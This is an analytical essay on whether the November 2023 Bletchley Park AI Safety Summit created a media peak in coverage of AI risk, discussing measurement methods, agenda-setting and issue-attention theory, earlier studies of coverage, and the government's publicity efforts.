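# The Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit of November 2023 as a Media Peak

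## What happened in the summit week, and what counts as a media peak

The AI Safety Summit was a meeting of governments, AI companies and researchers that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park, north of London, on 1 and 2 November 2023. It was the first international summit on the dangers of artificial intelligence, and for some days around it the press covered those dangers unusually heavily. The summit may have caused this increase in coverage, or the increase may have come from interest in AI that had already been high since the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Both explanations can be partly true, and it is difficult to say how much of the attention each accounts for.

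Even before any counting, there is some support for the idea of a wave of attention. In the week after the summit, Wendy Hall and Trisha Ray wrote for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, that discussion of AI governance had drawn more public attention since ChatGPT and had turned sharply toward catastrophic and existential risk. Existential risk means the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Sunak (2023), the summit's host, drew on this earlier attention in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, quoting a statement from earlier that year in which hundreds of AI experts listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

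Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister of the United Kingdom from 2022 to 2024, had been pressing for months for Britain to lead the international effort to regulate AI. The summit's venue, Bletchley Park, was famous for its role in the Second World War. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) reminded his guests that codebreakers there, including the mathematician Alan Turing, had cracked the German Enigma cipher and used what he called the world's first electronic computer.

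The main events of the week, in order:

- 26 October: Sunak speaks on the risks of AI at the Royal Society in London.
- 26 October: UN Secretary-General António Guterres launches an advisory body on AI in New York.
- 30 October: President Joe Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI at the White House.
- 30 October: The leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, welcome a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers.
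- 1 November: The summit opens, and the British government publishes the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement on AI risk.
- 1 November: US Vice President Kamala Harris gives a speech on AI at the US Embassy in London.
- 2 November: The summit closes, and Sunak interviews the businessman Elon Musk at Lancaster House in London.

Newsrooms could anticipate most of this. The summit was a scheduled event, and the British government had published five objectives for it on 4 September. Six days before Harris's speech, *Statement by Press Secretary Kirsten Allen* (Allen, 2023) announced "a major policy speech" and gave the date and city.

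The entries depend on the summit to different degrees. Harris was in London because of it. The leaders of the G7 (2023) ended their statement by looking forward to it, though their code came out of their own process, named after Hiroshima. Guterres, in *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*, did not mention Bletchley Park. He talked about a year of chatbots, voice cloning and image generators, and looked ahead to the UN's own summit in September 2024. His press conference looks more like a product of the wider wave of attention to AI. The executive order is harder to place. Biden signed it two days before the summit, and the Federal Register published it as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) on the day the summit opened. A story about the order adds to the week's total, but the total can't show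 whether the summit caused the story.

### Three measures of attention

A media peak is a short period in which news coverage of an issue is well above its level in the weeks before and after, whatever the cause. The salience wave is the longer rise in press and public attention to AI that began with ChatGPT and went on for months. When a peak occurs during a wave, the raw figure for the week includes both, and separating them requires a baseline, an estimate of the coverage expected without the event. Before estimating a baseline, researchers have to choose a measure, usually the number of articles, the share of all news, or search interest.

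The simplest way to measure a media peak is to choose a set of outlets and some search terms, then count the matching stories for each day. But this gives a front-page lead the same weight as a paragraph on an inside page. The communication scholars McCombs and Shaw addressed this problem in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972) by sorting stories into major and minor ones. A television item was major if it ran for 45 seconds or more or was one of the three lead stories. A newspaper story was major if it led the front page, or if it had a three-column headline and at least a third of it was political news. Few counts from modern databases make this distinction. They also tend to count copies, so a news agency report carried by fifty websites adds fifty to the total, though only one newsroom did any reporting. The result also depends heavily on the search terms. Searching for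 "AI" brings in every product launch, while "existential risk" misses a story about AI and bioweapons that doesn't use the phrase.

The share of all news is the number of stories on the issue divided by the number of stories on everything. This corrects for a database that grows over the years and for slow news days, when every subject gets less coverage. The share also depends on how much other news there is, which is both useful and a drawback. Suppose that outlets publish 10,000 stories in a week and 200 of them concern AI, a share of 2 percent. If a war breaks out and the total rises to 20,000, the share falls to 1 percent even if the number of AI stories stays the same. This could plausibly have happened around the summit, when the war between Israel and Hamas was less than a month old. *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (Office of the Federal Register, 2023) shows that a reporter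 brought up the Israeli prime minister even at the signing of Biden's order on AI.

Search interest measures public attention rather than news coverage. The usual tool is Google Trends, which scores a search term's popularity on a scale where 100 is its highest point in the chosen period and place. The score doesn't show how many people searched, so 100 can mean a national obsession or a modest week in a quiet year. It also doesn't show why they searched, since a student who wants help with an essay and a reader who fears extinction may both type "AI". It leaves out anyone who read a story but didn't search for more.

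These measures can disagree, and there is some reason to expect that they would for the summit. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* judged the event a brief success for the prime minister but one that voters were unlikely to notice much. This is a London think tank's judgement, not a survey finding, but it is a reason not to treat heavy coverage as proof that the public was paying attention.

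### From press attention to public attention

The best-known reason why the number of stories the press runs might matter is agenda-setting, the idea that the news media have little power over what people think but a good deal over which issues they think about. McCombs and Shaw tested this during the American presidential campaign of 1968. In September and October they asked 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not yet firmly decided how to vote, to name the key issues regardless of what the politicians were saying. Over roughly the same weeks they coded the political content of the nine newspapers, magazines and television networks that supplied nearly all the town's political news. The correlation between the emphasis on issues in the news and the emphasis among voters was +.967 for major news items and +.979 for minor ones, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

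In 18 of 24 comparisons, McCombs and Shaw found that the issues voters considered important followed the news as a whole more closely than the news about their own candidate. This counts against the rival explanation that voters notice mainly the news about their own candidate.

The figures still deserve some caution. The paper's tables list only five main issues, and with so few points a near-perfect correlation is less surprising than it looks. McCombs and Shaw also compared voters as a group with the media as a group, at a single moment. They acknowledged that such correlations do not prove that the media set the agenda, since editors might have been following their readers. But they pointed out that five of the nine outlets were national and none of the others came from Chapel Hill, so it was easier to believe that the voters had adjusted to the news than the reverse.

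"The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media" (McCombs and Shaw, 1972) notes in passing that the media's emphasis reflected, to a considerable degree, the emphasis of the candidates. So the press may set the public's agenda while politicians set a good part of the press's agenda. A prime minister who calls a summit is trying to influence what the press covers. A rise in coverage afterwards would be a sign that he had succeeded, provided that coverage would not have risen anyway.

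Agenda-setting in this early form concerns how much attention an issue gets. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, described how the field later moved on to the attributes of issues, which brought it close to the study of framing. A frame is the choice of what a story presents as the problem, its cause and its remedy. In his speech that week, Sunak presented the problem as what the most capable future models might do, from help with biological weapons to a loss of human control. He attributed the danger partly to companies that compete to build the best model quickly and are alone in testing it, and he proposed a government institute to test the models, with no rush to regulate. Harris (2023), in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, accepted that such threats were profound but asked whether it was not also "existential" for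 an old man to lose his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm. She blamed companies that put profit first when governments leave them alone, and she wanted legislation. A count of articles would record both speeches as stories about AI risk but would not show how their framing differed.

The economist Anthony Downs argued in *Up and down with ecology* (1972) that most domestic problems in the United States go through an "issue-attention cycle", in which a problem suddenly becomes prominent, stays prominent for a short time and then fades, though it is still largely unresolved. The cycle has five stages. In the first, the problem exists but the public does not notice it. The second is alarmed discovery and enthusiasm for a solution, the third is a growing sense of what the solution would cost, and the fourth is a gradual decline of interest. In the fifth, the issue enters what Downs,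 as quoted by the policy scholar Matthew Cahn, called a twilight of lesser attention or "spasmodic recurrences of interest".

A media peak rises and falls like such a cycle, but it lasts days, whereas a cycle can last years. The week of the summit might have been the height of the alarmed discovery that began with ChatGPT, or it might have been an early, brief return of interest in an issue already in decline. It is impossible to tell which from the week's coverage alone, so one has to look at the months before and after.

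*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), a test of Downs's idea, found that organizational activity peaks either when public concern is greatest or just afterward. The study covered American domestic policy, so it is far from certain that the finding applies to summits. If it does, a summit in the first year after ChatGPT is what we would expect the wave of public attention to produce, and the wave also explains some of the summit's headlines. In the last stage of Downs's cycle, the institutions that governments set up while interest was high usually survive, and they often have some effect after the public has turned away. The British and American governments each announced such an institution, an AI Safety Institute, in the same week.

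### Is a summit a pseudo-event?

The historian Daniel Boorstin introduced the word "pseudo-event" in 1961 for an occasion staged to be reported. The Monkey Cage's *Reintroducing Pseudo-Events* (2007), a post on a political science blog, lists his criteria. A pseudo-event happens because someone has "planned, planted, or incited" it, not spontaneously. Its main purpose, though not always its only one, is to get the media to report or reproduce it. Its relation to the underlying reality is ambiguous. Boorstin's typical example was an interview, as opposed to a train wreck or an earthquake.

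Parts of the summit week fit this very well. At 09:24 on 1 November, the radio station LBC's *Vice president Harris sets out measures to limit risk* (2023) reported what Harris "will say" in London about profit-seeking companies, bias and disinformation, more than four hours before she began to speak at 13:43. Half an hour before the speech, reporters received excerpts of the prepared text in a pool report, which one journalist writes for all the others (Bilbassy-Charters, 2023, *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023*). The conversation with Musk fits better still. Henshall (2023), in *Elon Musk Tells Rishi Sunak AI Will Eliminate the Need for Jobs*, reported that Sunak went back to London to interview him shortly after closing the summit. The two men negotiated nothing; they talked on a stage and then took questions from journalists, and the recording was posted on Musk's own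 X account, according to Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

The Declaration was partly stagecraft, in that its timing gave journalists a result on the opening day. *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), the UK Government's press release, announced the agreement of 28 countries and the European Union while describing the talks as still under way, so diplomats must have settled the text beforehand. But a text that both China and the United States will sign takes real bargaining, even if that happens before the summit.

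Governments also did business at Bletchley Park. About 150 representatives attended, according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). On the second day, the countries present agreed to support a report on the state of the science under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A smaller group agreed with the developers on a plan for testing new models before release. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies or company divisions, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Both documents come from the host, which had reasons to make the meeting sound productive. But outside reporting suggests that other governments had some influence. TRT World, the Turkish broadcaster, reported on the opening day that London had had to scale back its ambitions, including the idea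 of a new regulatory body, because others lacked enthusiasm. A host does not usually have to make such concessions at an event staged purely for publicity.

Hall and Ray report that China's vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, sat in on the closed meetings of government leaders on the second day, which nobody publicly acknowledged at the time. Under Boorstin's definition, the organizers should have wanted such a good story widely reported. They kept it quiet, presumably because the meeting mattered to them for some other reason. The secrecy also makes the week's coverage a poor guide to how much governments negotiated, since reporters had the speeches and the interview in full but could not enter the room where the leaders met.

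## The rise in attention to AI risk before the summit

A baseline for coverage in the summit week has to come from the eleven months between the release of ChatGPT and the opening at Bletchley Park. Several researchers counted or read AI stories from this period, and their work leaves little doubt that coverage rose steeply until the end of May 2023 and focused more on danger. Their work is much less useful for the late summer and early autumn, which matter most for the baseline.

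### From product launches to warnings

At first the rise was mostly about products. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) counted 748 headlines about ChatGPT and AI in December 2022 and 2,716 in February 2023. In early February, Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard, and Microsoft relaunched its search engine Bing with OpenAI's technology. In *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, Xian, Li and colleagues (2024) found a spike in stories about corporate technology over the next two weeks, which they tentatively link to these launches. Their sample contained 24,827 English-language articles on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. About 12 percent of the articles (3,076) came from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute companies' press releases rather than journalism.

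Warnings about AI became big news in the spring of 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. More than a thousand people from universities, politics and the technology industry, including Elon Musk, signed it. According to *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024), much of the media attention after the letter went to long-term risks and fears of human extinction. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and her co-authors at the DAIR Institute, a research group she founded, replied immediately to the letter, asking for attention to concrete, short-term risks instead.

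At the start of May, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of neural networks, left Google and warned that AI could threaten human existence. His departure made news because he had helped create the technology and had worked for a company that sold it. Two days after The Independent reported his warning, the White House hosted the heads of large technology companies to discuss responsible AI. Xian and colleagues found a surge in stories on regulation and security in the week of 7 May and suggest that the White House meeting may explain it. Hinton's warning may also explain some of it, since weekly counts can't separate the effects of events so close together.

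On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released the one-sentence statement on extinction that Sunak would quote in October. Its signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement did not explain how extinction might happen, which made it easy to quote and probably easier to sign.

The last of these warnings came in early June from Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who advised Prime Minister Sunak on AI. He said that within two years AI could be powerful enough to kill many humans. Nerlich (2023) writes in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, a post on a University of Nottingham blog, that many newspapers reported the warning. She also describes a cartoon from those weeks in which a man in a pub mentions the two years and adds that at least he can stop worrying about climate change, a joke that depends on readers already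 knowing the story.

Nerlich also tried to measure how widely existential risk was being discussed. On 8 June she searched Nexis, a large news database, for items that combined the phrase "existential risk" with AI. She found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, of which about 200 were in UK newspapers, the first from 2007. The number began to climb around 2017, five years before ChatGPT, so journalists already had a vocabulary for the subject by the spring of 2023. But the UK total averages only about one article a month, and her search phrase was narrow. The extinction statement doesn't contain it, so she would have missed any report that quoted the statement without using the phrase elsewhere. Her totals are good evidence that the subject was older than the 2023 wave of coverage, but they don't reliably show the size of that wave and can't be compared with a count from November.

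### How much of the coverage was about danger

The most useful count for the British press is by Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*. They searched UK news outlets for headlines about AI and chatbots from 1 January to 30 May 2023, read all 671 that qualified and sorted them into themes. The largest theme, which they called "impending danger", had 248 headlines, or 37 percent. Another 173 headlines explained the technology or announced a new feature, 89 were about benefits, and 77 were about errors and misuse.

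"Impending danger" is a much wider category than existential risk. Roe and Perkins's examples include a Daily Mail headline about AI putting a quarter of jobs at risk and an Independent headline in which Musk warned of "annihilation". The 37 percent therefore doesn't measure how often British papers wrote about extinction, but it does show that alarm was the most common tone in headlines about AI before the government had announced any summit. The theme was common in broadsheets as well as tabloids, accounting for half of the headlines in the Daily Star, 47 percent of those in The Times and about a third of those in The Guardian.

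Roe and Perkins's study has gaps that limit comparison with November. Their sample ends on the day of the extinction statement, so it misses most of the reaction. They also break the themes down by newspaper, not by month, so we can't tell whether the share of alarming headlines was rising or what share to expect in the autumn.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared news coverage from the six months before ChatGPT's release with coverage from the six months after it, using 5,846 articles from 18 of the world's most visited free news sites in English. A language-processing program labelled every sentence that mentioned AI, 49,120 in all, with "semantic frames". A semantic frame is the type of situation that a word refers to. The word "warning", for example, implies a person who warns and something to be warned about. Semantic frames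 are different from the frames studied in framing research.

Danger-related frames rose from 1.76 percent of all frames before the release to 2.19 percent after it. The change looks small because most words in any sentence have nothing to do with danger. The share of articles with at least one such frame rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. Two annotators read a sample of 400 sentences that contained danger frames, half from each period, and noted AI's role in each. One annotator judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones, while the other's figures were 31 and 67.5 percent. Many of the added dangers were specific, such as fraud with the help of chatbots, but the share of sentences with a vague or very general threat from AI also roughly doubled.

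The number of articles grew far more than their content changed. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, slightly more than a sixfold increase, although the paper's abstract gives a tenfold rise. Combining these averages with the shares above gives about 50 articles a month with a danger frame before ChatGPT and about 377 after it. Had the share stayed at 37.7 percent, the later figure would still have been about 317. Readers therefore came across many more stories about the dangers of AI mainly because there were many more stories about AI. The summit may have worked differently, since risk was its official subject and it could have raised the share without much effect on the total. This can't be tested with the data, which end on 31 May. The size of the growth is also uncertain, because Ryazanov and colleagues found their articles through Google and acknowledge signs that it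 favours recent pages.

None of this separates existential risk from present harms, meaning harms from systems already in use. Bruinsma and colleagues tried to separate them for Sweden. They searched the opinion sections of Swedish newspapers from 2000 to 25 October 2023 and kept the 74 pieces that were really about AI. Human coders classed a piece as short-term if its central argument concerned a concrete risk here and now, such as racial bias in police facial recognition, and as long-term if it dealt with hypothetical scenarios or threats to humanity's existence. They found 31 short-term pieces, 11 long-term ones and 32 without risk at their core. From January 2023 the short-term pieces increased sharply and the long-term ones only modestly. Politicians wrote 14 of the 74 pieces and never argued about long-term risk, while one mathematician seems to have written four of the 11 long-term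 pieces.

This is hard to reconcile with the impression that extinction dominated the debate, but the Swedish sample is small and consists of opinion pieces, which depend on who chooses to write and what editors accept. Its advantage over the other studies is that the search ended the day before Sunak's speech at the Royal Society, so it covers almost the whole period before the summit. There is no particular reason to think British opinion pages looked the same, since Britain had a prime minister who talked about existential threats and an adviser who put a date on them. If they did look the same, a summit week full of extinction stories would have been a clear break.

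Horváthová's *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (2025), a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, examined coverage of existential risk in the British press. She searched UK newspapers from ChatGPT's release to 30 May 2023 with a long list of keywords, got 423 results and judged 196 of them relevant. That is about as many articles in six months as Nerlich's narrower search had found since 2007.

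Most of the 196 articles mentioned the risk only in passing. Horváthová then chose five for close reading and found that they typically quoted a warning from an influential person and changed the subject without explaining how the catastrophe might happen. One, from a Scottish newspaper, mentioned the "existential threat" because Sunak had met the heads of AI companies to discuss it, then turned to regulation, disinformation and what AI might do for Scotland's life sciences industry. Horváthová openly opposes the focus on distant dangers, and she picked the five articles for their variety, so they don't represent the press as a whole. Her corpus also ends in May, so it doesn't cover the summit in November. But her reading gives reason to doubt any count of articles from the summit week, since a story may include the words "existential risk" and still be about something else.

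### How the wave led to the summit

The meeting in the Scottish article took place on 24 May, when Sunak received Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. In *Ground zero for AI safety*, written for TIME magazine, Perrigo (2025) presents the visit as a consequence of ChatGPT's success. The joint statement issued afterwards, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (UK government, 2023), listed the risks they had discussed, from disinformation to "existential threats". It described the UK as well placed to lead the international discussion of safeguards, but did not mention a summit.

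On 7 June 2023, while Sunak was in Washington ahead of talks with Biden, his office announced that Britain would hold the first major global summit on AI safety that autumn. Near the top, the UK government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, gave as the reason that dozens of leading experts had warned the week before that AI might endanger humanity in similar ways to pandemics or nuclear weapons. This warning was the extinction statement of 30 May. The release also referred to the Downing Street meeting and to the G7 summit at Hiroshima in May, where leaders had agreed on the need for a shared approach.

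This is fairly direct evidence that the wave of attention helped produce the summit, though not that the extinction statement did so alone. Sunak and the three company heads were already using the word "existential" six days before the statement came out, and governments rarely plan an international summit in a week. More likely, the attention throughout the spring made the idea attractive, and the statement gave the government something to cite. That is an inference from the dates, since the reasons a government gives in a press release are not necessarily the ones behind its decision.

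The government also had other reasons for holding a summit. The release praised Brexit for letting Britain act faster on a changing market, and it announced that the American data company Palantir would make the UK its European headquarters for AI development. Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023) reported on 12 June that the prime minister would tell technology leaders he wanted the country to be both the intellectual and the geographical home of AI regulation. Clifford's concern was more practical. He told TIME that until 2023 governments had protocols for communicating with each other but none for OpenAI and Anthropic. Given these aims, Sunak might have looked for an international role in AI even in a year with less press coverage of its dangers, but it seems much less likely that he would have called a summit about those dangers at a few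 months' notice.

Some of the people who drew attention to AI risk in the spring also worked with the government and helped to bring about the summit. The three executives who met Sunak on 24 May all signed the extinction statement, and two of them, Hassabis and Amodei, supplied supportive quotations for the government's press release on the summit. Clifford, whose two-year warning had made headlines in June, was by August one of the two people in charge of preparing the event, according to Reuters' *Britain appoints tech expert, diplomat to spearhead its AI summit* (2023).

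How much of the attention came from the summit, rather than from the wave of interest that followed ChatGPT's release, depends on the comparison used. If ChatGPT had never come out, there would probably have been no summit, so by that comparison nearly all the coverage in early November was due to the wave. The summit's own effect can only be isolated by comparing the actual coverage with what there would have been if the wave had happened but Sunak had not called a summit. A baseline is meant to capture this second comparison.

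Even a baseline taken from the months between June and October includes some coverage of the summit, which was in the news from the day it was announced. Manila Bulletin's *UK to host world's first AI summit* (2023) described the aim as limiting the technology's "potential doomsday risks". The most recent headline in Nerlich's British results, from The Times, was also about the summit. Subtracting this baseline from the November figure removes a little of the summit's own effect along with the earlier rise in attention, so the excess coverage will come out slightly too low.

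### Whether attention was still rising by September

Attention rose overall from January to May. Roe and Perkins counted 38 headlines in January, 133 in February, 127 in March, 178 in April and 195 in May. This is a fivefold increase, as they say in their results, though they call it threefold in their conclusion. Of the seven groups of newspapers, four peaked in May, the Daily Mail matched its April figure, and The Times and the group of smaller outlets peaked in April. Roe and Perkins concluded that coverage had not yet begun to decline. Horváthová's weekly count for existential risk also peaks in May. But growth had already slowed by then. Roe and Perkins's total more than tripled between January and February but rose by only about 10 percent between April and May.

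The evidence is thin after the spring. Xian and colleagues followed the news until 18 November, but the surges they discuss by date are from February and May, with none from the summer. If coverage had kept climbing as it did in the spring, they would be expected to mention a later surge, but they offer these only as examples. Their figures show that the British press gave the subject unusual weight. Regulation and security made up 31 percent of the UK articles, compared with 16 percent of the whole collection. Because the collection runs past the summit, some of that weight may come from coverage of the summit itself.

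Brazil provides a second indirect sign. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) found an average of 14.7 articles about AI a day. The median was 14, so a few exceptional days did not inflate the average much. Only four days stood out statistically, one on 13 July 2023 and three in February 2024, when the country's electoral court made rules on AI in election campaigns. None were in September. However, a test for unusual days will miss a slow rise or fall, and Brazilian newsrooms had their own reasons for covering AI.

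None of these studies gives a figure for September 2023, so it is unclear whether attention was rising, flat or falling by then. Most likely, the rise had ended during the summer and coverage stayed well above its 2022 level, perhaps near its May level or somewhat below it. This conclusion is tentative, and the evidence for the British press is weaker still, because the best count of its coverage stops in May.

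The choice of baseline strongly affects the later calculation. Between January and May, the monthly totals in Roe and Perkins grew by about 39 headlines a month. Without a summit, November would have had about 430 headlines if that growth had continued, or 195 if the level had stayed flat after May. If the same search had found 500 headlines in November, the excess would be 70 with continued growth and 305 with a flat level. The flat level is the better starting point because growth had slowed by May and nothing from the summer suggests a new rise. A falling level is a more important alternative to test than continued growth.

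## How the British government made the summit newsworthy

The British government announced the summit in June 2023 and then had almost five months to keep it in the news before it took place. At first it released very little. On 17 August, *Bletchley Park to host UK's AI safety summit in November* (2023), an article on the technology news site UKTN, still relied on other outlets' reports for the venue. It also cited Politico's report that diplomats from several countries were confused about the plans. An embassy official had told Politico that the early November date was "pretty vague".

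A week later, on 24 August, the UK government's press release *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November* announced the summit's dates and venue. It quoted Sunak, the technology secretary Michelle Donelan, the foreign secretary James Cleverly and the head of the trust that runs Bletchley Park, so a reporter could write a complete story without seeking further comment. The government said the names of the guests and the arrangements for press accreditation would follow "in due course". The BBC's *Bletchley Park to host AI safety talks in November* used Sunak's quotation from the release and mentioned that Alan Turing had worked at the site. The story also ran abroad the same day, in The Malaysian Insight's *Historic UK codebreaking base to host 'world-first' AI safety summit* (2023), which included background on Enigma and the end of the war.

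The government published its five objectives on 4 September and the agenda on 16 October. These documents probably produced more argument than news. Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest*, the newsletter of a British campaign group, collected coverage of the summit and found that pieces published beforehand tended to focus on who was excluded, the emphasis on frontier AI and geopolitical manoeuvring. The group had helped to organize an open letter against the summit's approach, so its selection may favour critical pieces. But the pattern is plausible, since critics can write about what a published list of topics leaves out.

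The objectives also gave the government its own standard for judging the summit. The first was a shared understanding of the risks, and after the summit ministers reported to the UK Parliament on each objective in turn. According to The Week's *Will Rishi Sunak's AI summit be a success?*, a government insider privately told the Financial Times that the organizers hoped for four key results, including an AI Safety Institute, an international panel to research the risks and the name of the next host country. By the end of the summit the government could point to all three, although the panel had become a group of advisers to a scientific report. Journalists who judged the summit by this list would have had to rate it well.

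Sunak opened the final week with a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October, in which he announced the institute and, according to Connected by Data, a £100 million fund for AI in healthcare and the life sciences. He wanted to warn of grave dangers without causing alarm, and one newspaper mocked this with a headline that paired his advice not to be alarmist with his admission that AI could be as dangerous as nuclear war. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, a comment for the Institute for Government, Gill described the run-up as turbulent and reported complaints about a narrow guest list and a gloomy focus, but he still thought the prime minister deserved credit for trying to lead. The photograph above his article shows Sunak at the lectern with the Conservative Party's slogan, "Long-term decisions for a brighter future", behind him.

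More spending announcements followed. Connected by Data lists a £118 million package for AI skills before the summit and two announcements on the opening day. One was for new computers in Bristol and Cambridge, which the government said would make British AI supercomputing 30 times more powerful. The other was for an £80 million programme for AI in developing countries, which Britain was funding with Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners. The Telegraph reported that Sunak would launch a chatbot to help people pay their taxes and access their pensions.

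None of these stories depended on what the delegates agreed, and a skills package or a supercomputer would have made some news in any week of the year. This complicates any estimate of excess coverage, because the government may have moved some of the early November stories there from other weeks. Moving them would raise the peak and slightly lower the weeks around it, so the summit would seem to have created more coverage than it did.

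The AI Safety Institute made news twice. Sunak announced it on 26 October and launched it on 2 November, when the government confirmed that it would grow out of the existing Frontier AI Taskforce. The government also wrote part of its account of the opening day before the delegates had met. Its release for 1 November, published by the news site NEN, said that Donelan "will" welcome the guests, call for international cooperation and highlight the consensus on the urgency of the matter.

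### The codebreakers, the guest list and China

In the August release, Donelan openly presented Bletchley Park as a "backdrop" that would reaffirm Britain's historic leadership in new technologies. The site's connection with AI safety was looser than this suggested, since its wartime staff were breaking codes. The government linked the site to AI by mentioning in the release two of the codebreakers, Jack Good and Donald Michie, who later wrote extensively about AI.

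Bletchley Park's history was enough for a news story on its own. In *The UK's AI summit is taking place at Bletchley Park*, an explainer for the Associated Press, Lawless described the mathematicians, crossword puzzlers and chess masters who had worked in the house, the decades of secrecy afterwards and the museum there today. She could have written nearly all of it before any delegates arrived. Because the Associated Press is a news agency, other outlets could also run the piece, and a local American broadcaster did.

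The guest list kept the summit in the news between announcements. When UKTN asked in August who would be invited, the technology department replied that it would not speculate. The Times reported that civil servants had wanted to keep Israel out of the talks, and PoliticsHome reported that key players were unconvinced by the event. In *Sunak's Bletchley Park gamble pays off*, a Spectator article, Heale recalled "much sneering" about whether anyone would come. These low expectations helped the government, whether or not it had encouraged them. When Kamala Harris, the European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and the heads of the leading AI companies did come, their presence counted as an achievement, and the Institute for Government listed it among the reasons Sunak would have been pleased.

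The list mattered for diplomacy as well as publicity. According to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, nine of the countries represented did not belong to the G7, the OECD (a club of mostly rich economies) or the Global Partnership on AI, the three main bodies in which governments were already discussing AI. The nine included Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Ukraine and China.

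China's invitation was the most disputed. In August, UKTN described the summit as a meeting of "like-minded" nations and mentioned speculation about whether China would attend. Once Britain had invited China, it was unclear whether Beijing would accept, and British politicians and commentators hostile to Beijing protested. China attended and signed the Declaration. Political reporters could follow all of this without knowing anything about AI, which probably brought the summit some coverage that a technical meeting would not have had.

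Sunak's staff treated China's attendance as a triumph. One insider told the New Statesman, a British political magazine, that getting the United States, the European Union and China into one room to begin the conversation was "incredible". Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, agreed that it was a "very big call" and assumed that Sunak had needed American consent. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he argued that no set of AI rules could be called global unless China signed it.

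Inviting China gave reporters one of their best stories, but it may also have kept one of the hardest subjects off the agenda. CSIS observed that the discussion of cyberattacks at Bletchley Park seemed to be limited to threats from non-state groups, whereas in Washington much of the concern about AI and cybersecurity was about China. After so much effort to get China to attend, starting an argument with it there would have been awkward.

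### What reporters could see at Bletchley Park

Reporters who travelled to the summit saw little of it. UKTN (2023) complained that most of the talks took place behind closed doors, while a "brigade" of journalists from all over the world had to stay in a media centre in another building. The organizers provided chaperones, a few short interviews and some off-the-record question sessions. Such sessions can help reporters understand events, but give them nothing to attribute to a named person.

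The government provided material for publication. The opening session was filmed, from Donelan's welcome to a message from King Charles. Sunak recorded a podcast with Politico and appeared on ITV's political programme Peston on the first day. He held a press conference on the second day, when the leaders' discussions were mostly closed. Officials also published summaries of the roundtables, the plan for testing AI models and the planned scientific report.

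So reporters had to rely mainly on participants for accounts of the closed sessions, and most participants had reason to make the sessions sound worthwhile. For example, Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review* relied on feedback from the chairs of the roundtables, which were closed to the press. The chairs, who included Donelan and Tino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reported a consensus that AI models need proper testing. Cuéllar also spoke to the press on the second day and praised the "good progress" on understanding the risks of more advanced models.

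Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of the AI company Inflection, told reporters that the formal discussions had revealed significant differences between countries of the north and south, and between supporters and opponents of open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. Reporters in the media centre could quote him, but they could not describe who had argued with whom or how the argument ended. Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit*, had the same difficulty with the main result of the second day, reporting in TIME that AI companies would give governments early access to their systems but that details were light.

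The talks were private, as is usual between governments, and delegates might have been less frank with cameras in the room. Because reporters could not see the talks, coverage was bound to focus more on what they could see: the documents prepared in advance, the famous guests, the speeches in London, Elon Musk's appearance on the evening of 2 November, and the critics, who were willing to talk.

### Sunak's conversation with Elon Musk

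The conversation took place at Lancaster House, a government mansion in central London, before an audience of business leaders. It lasted about 50 minutes, according to The Independent, and Sunak asked the questions. The New European's *Sunak's toadying interview with Elon Musk* remarked that until the two men began, it had not occurred to anyone that the prime minister would be the one interviewing Musk.

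Journalists seem to have had no chance to question Sunak and Musk after their interview. The New Statesman's eyewitness account, *Sunak's softball interview with Elon Musk was embarrassing to watch* (2023), reports that the press sat in the back rows on one side and had no opportunity to ask anything. A Sky News report republished by the website Newsio agrees, and adds that business leaders could ask questions. Silicon UK reported that the pair took questions from journalists afterwards, apparently by mistake. Reporters therefore could not use Sunak's most-discussed appearance of the week to ask him about the agreements he had just announced.

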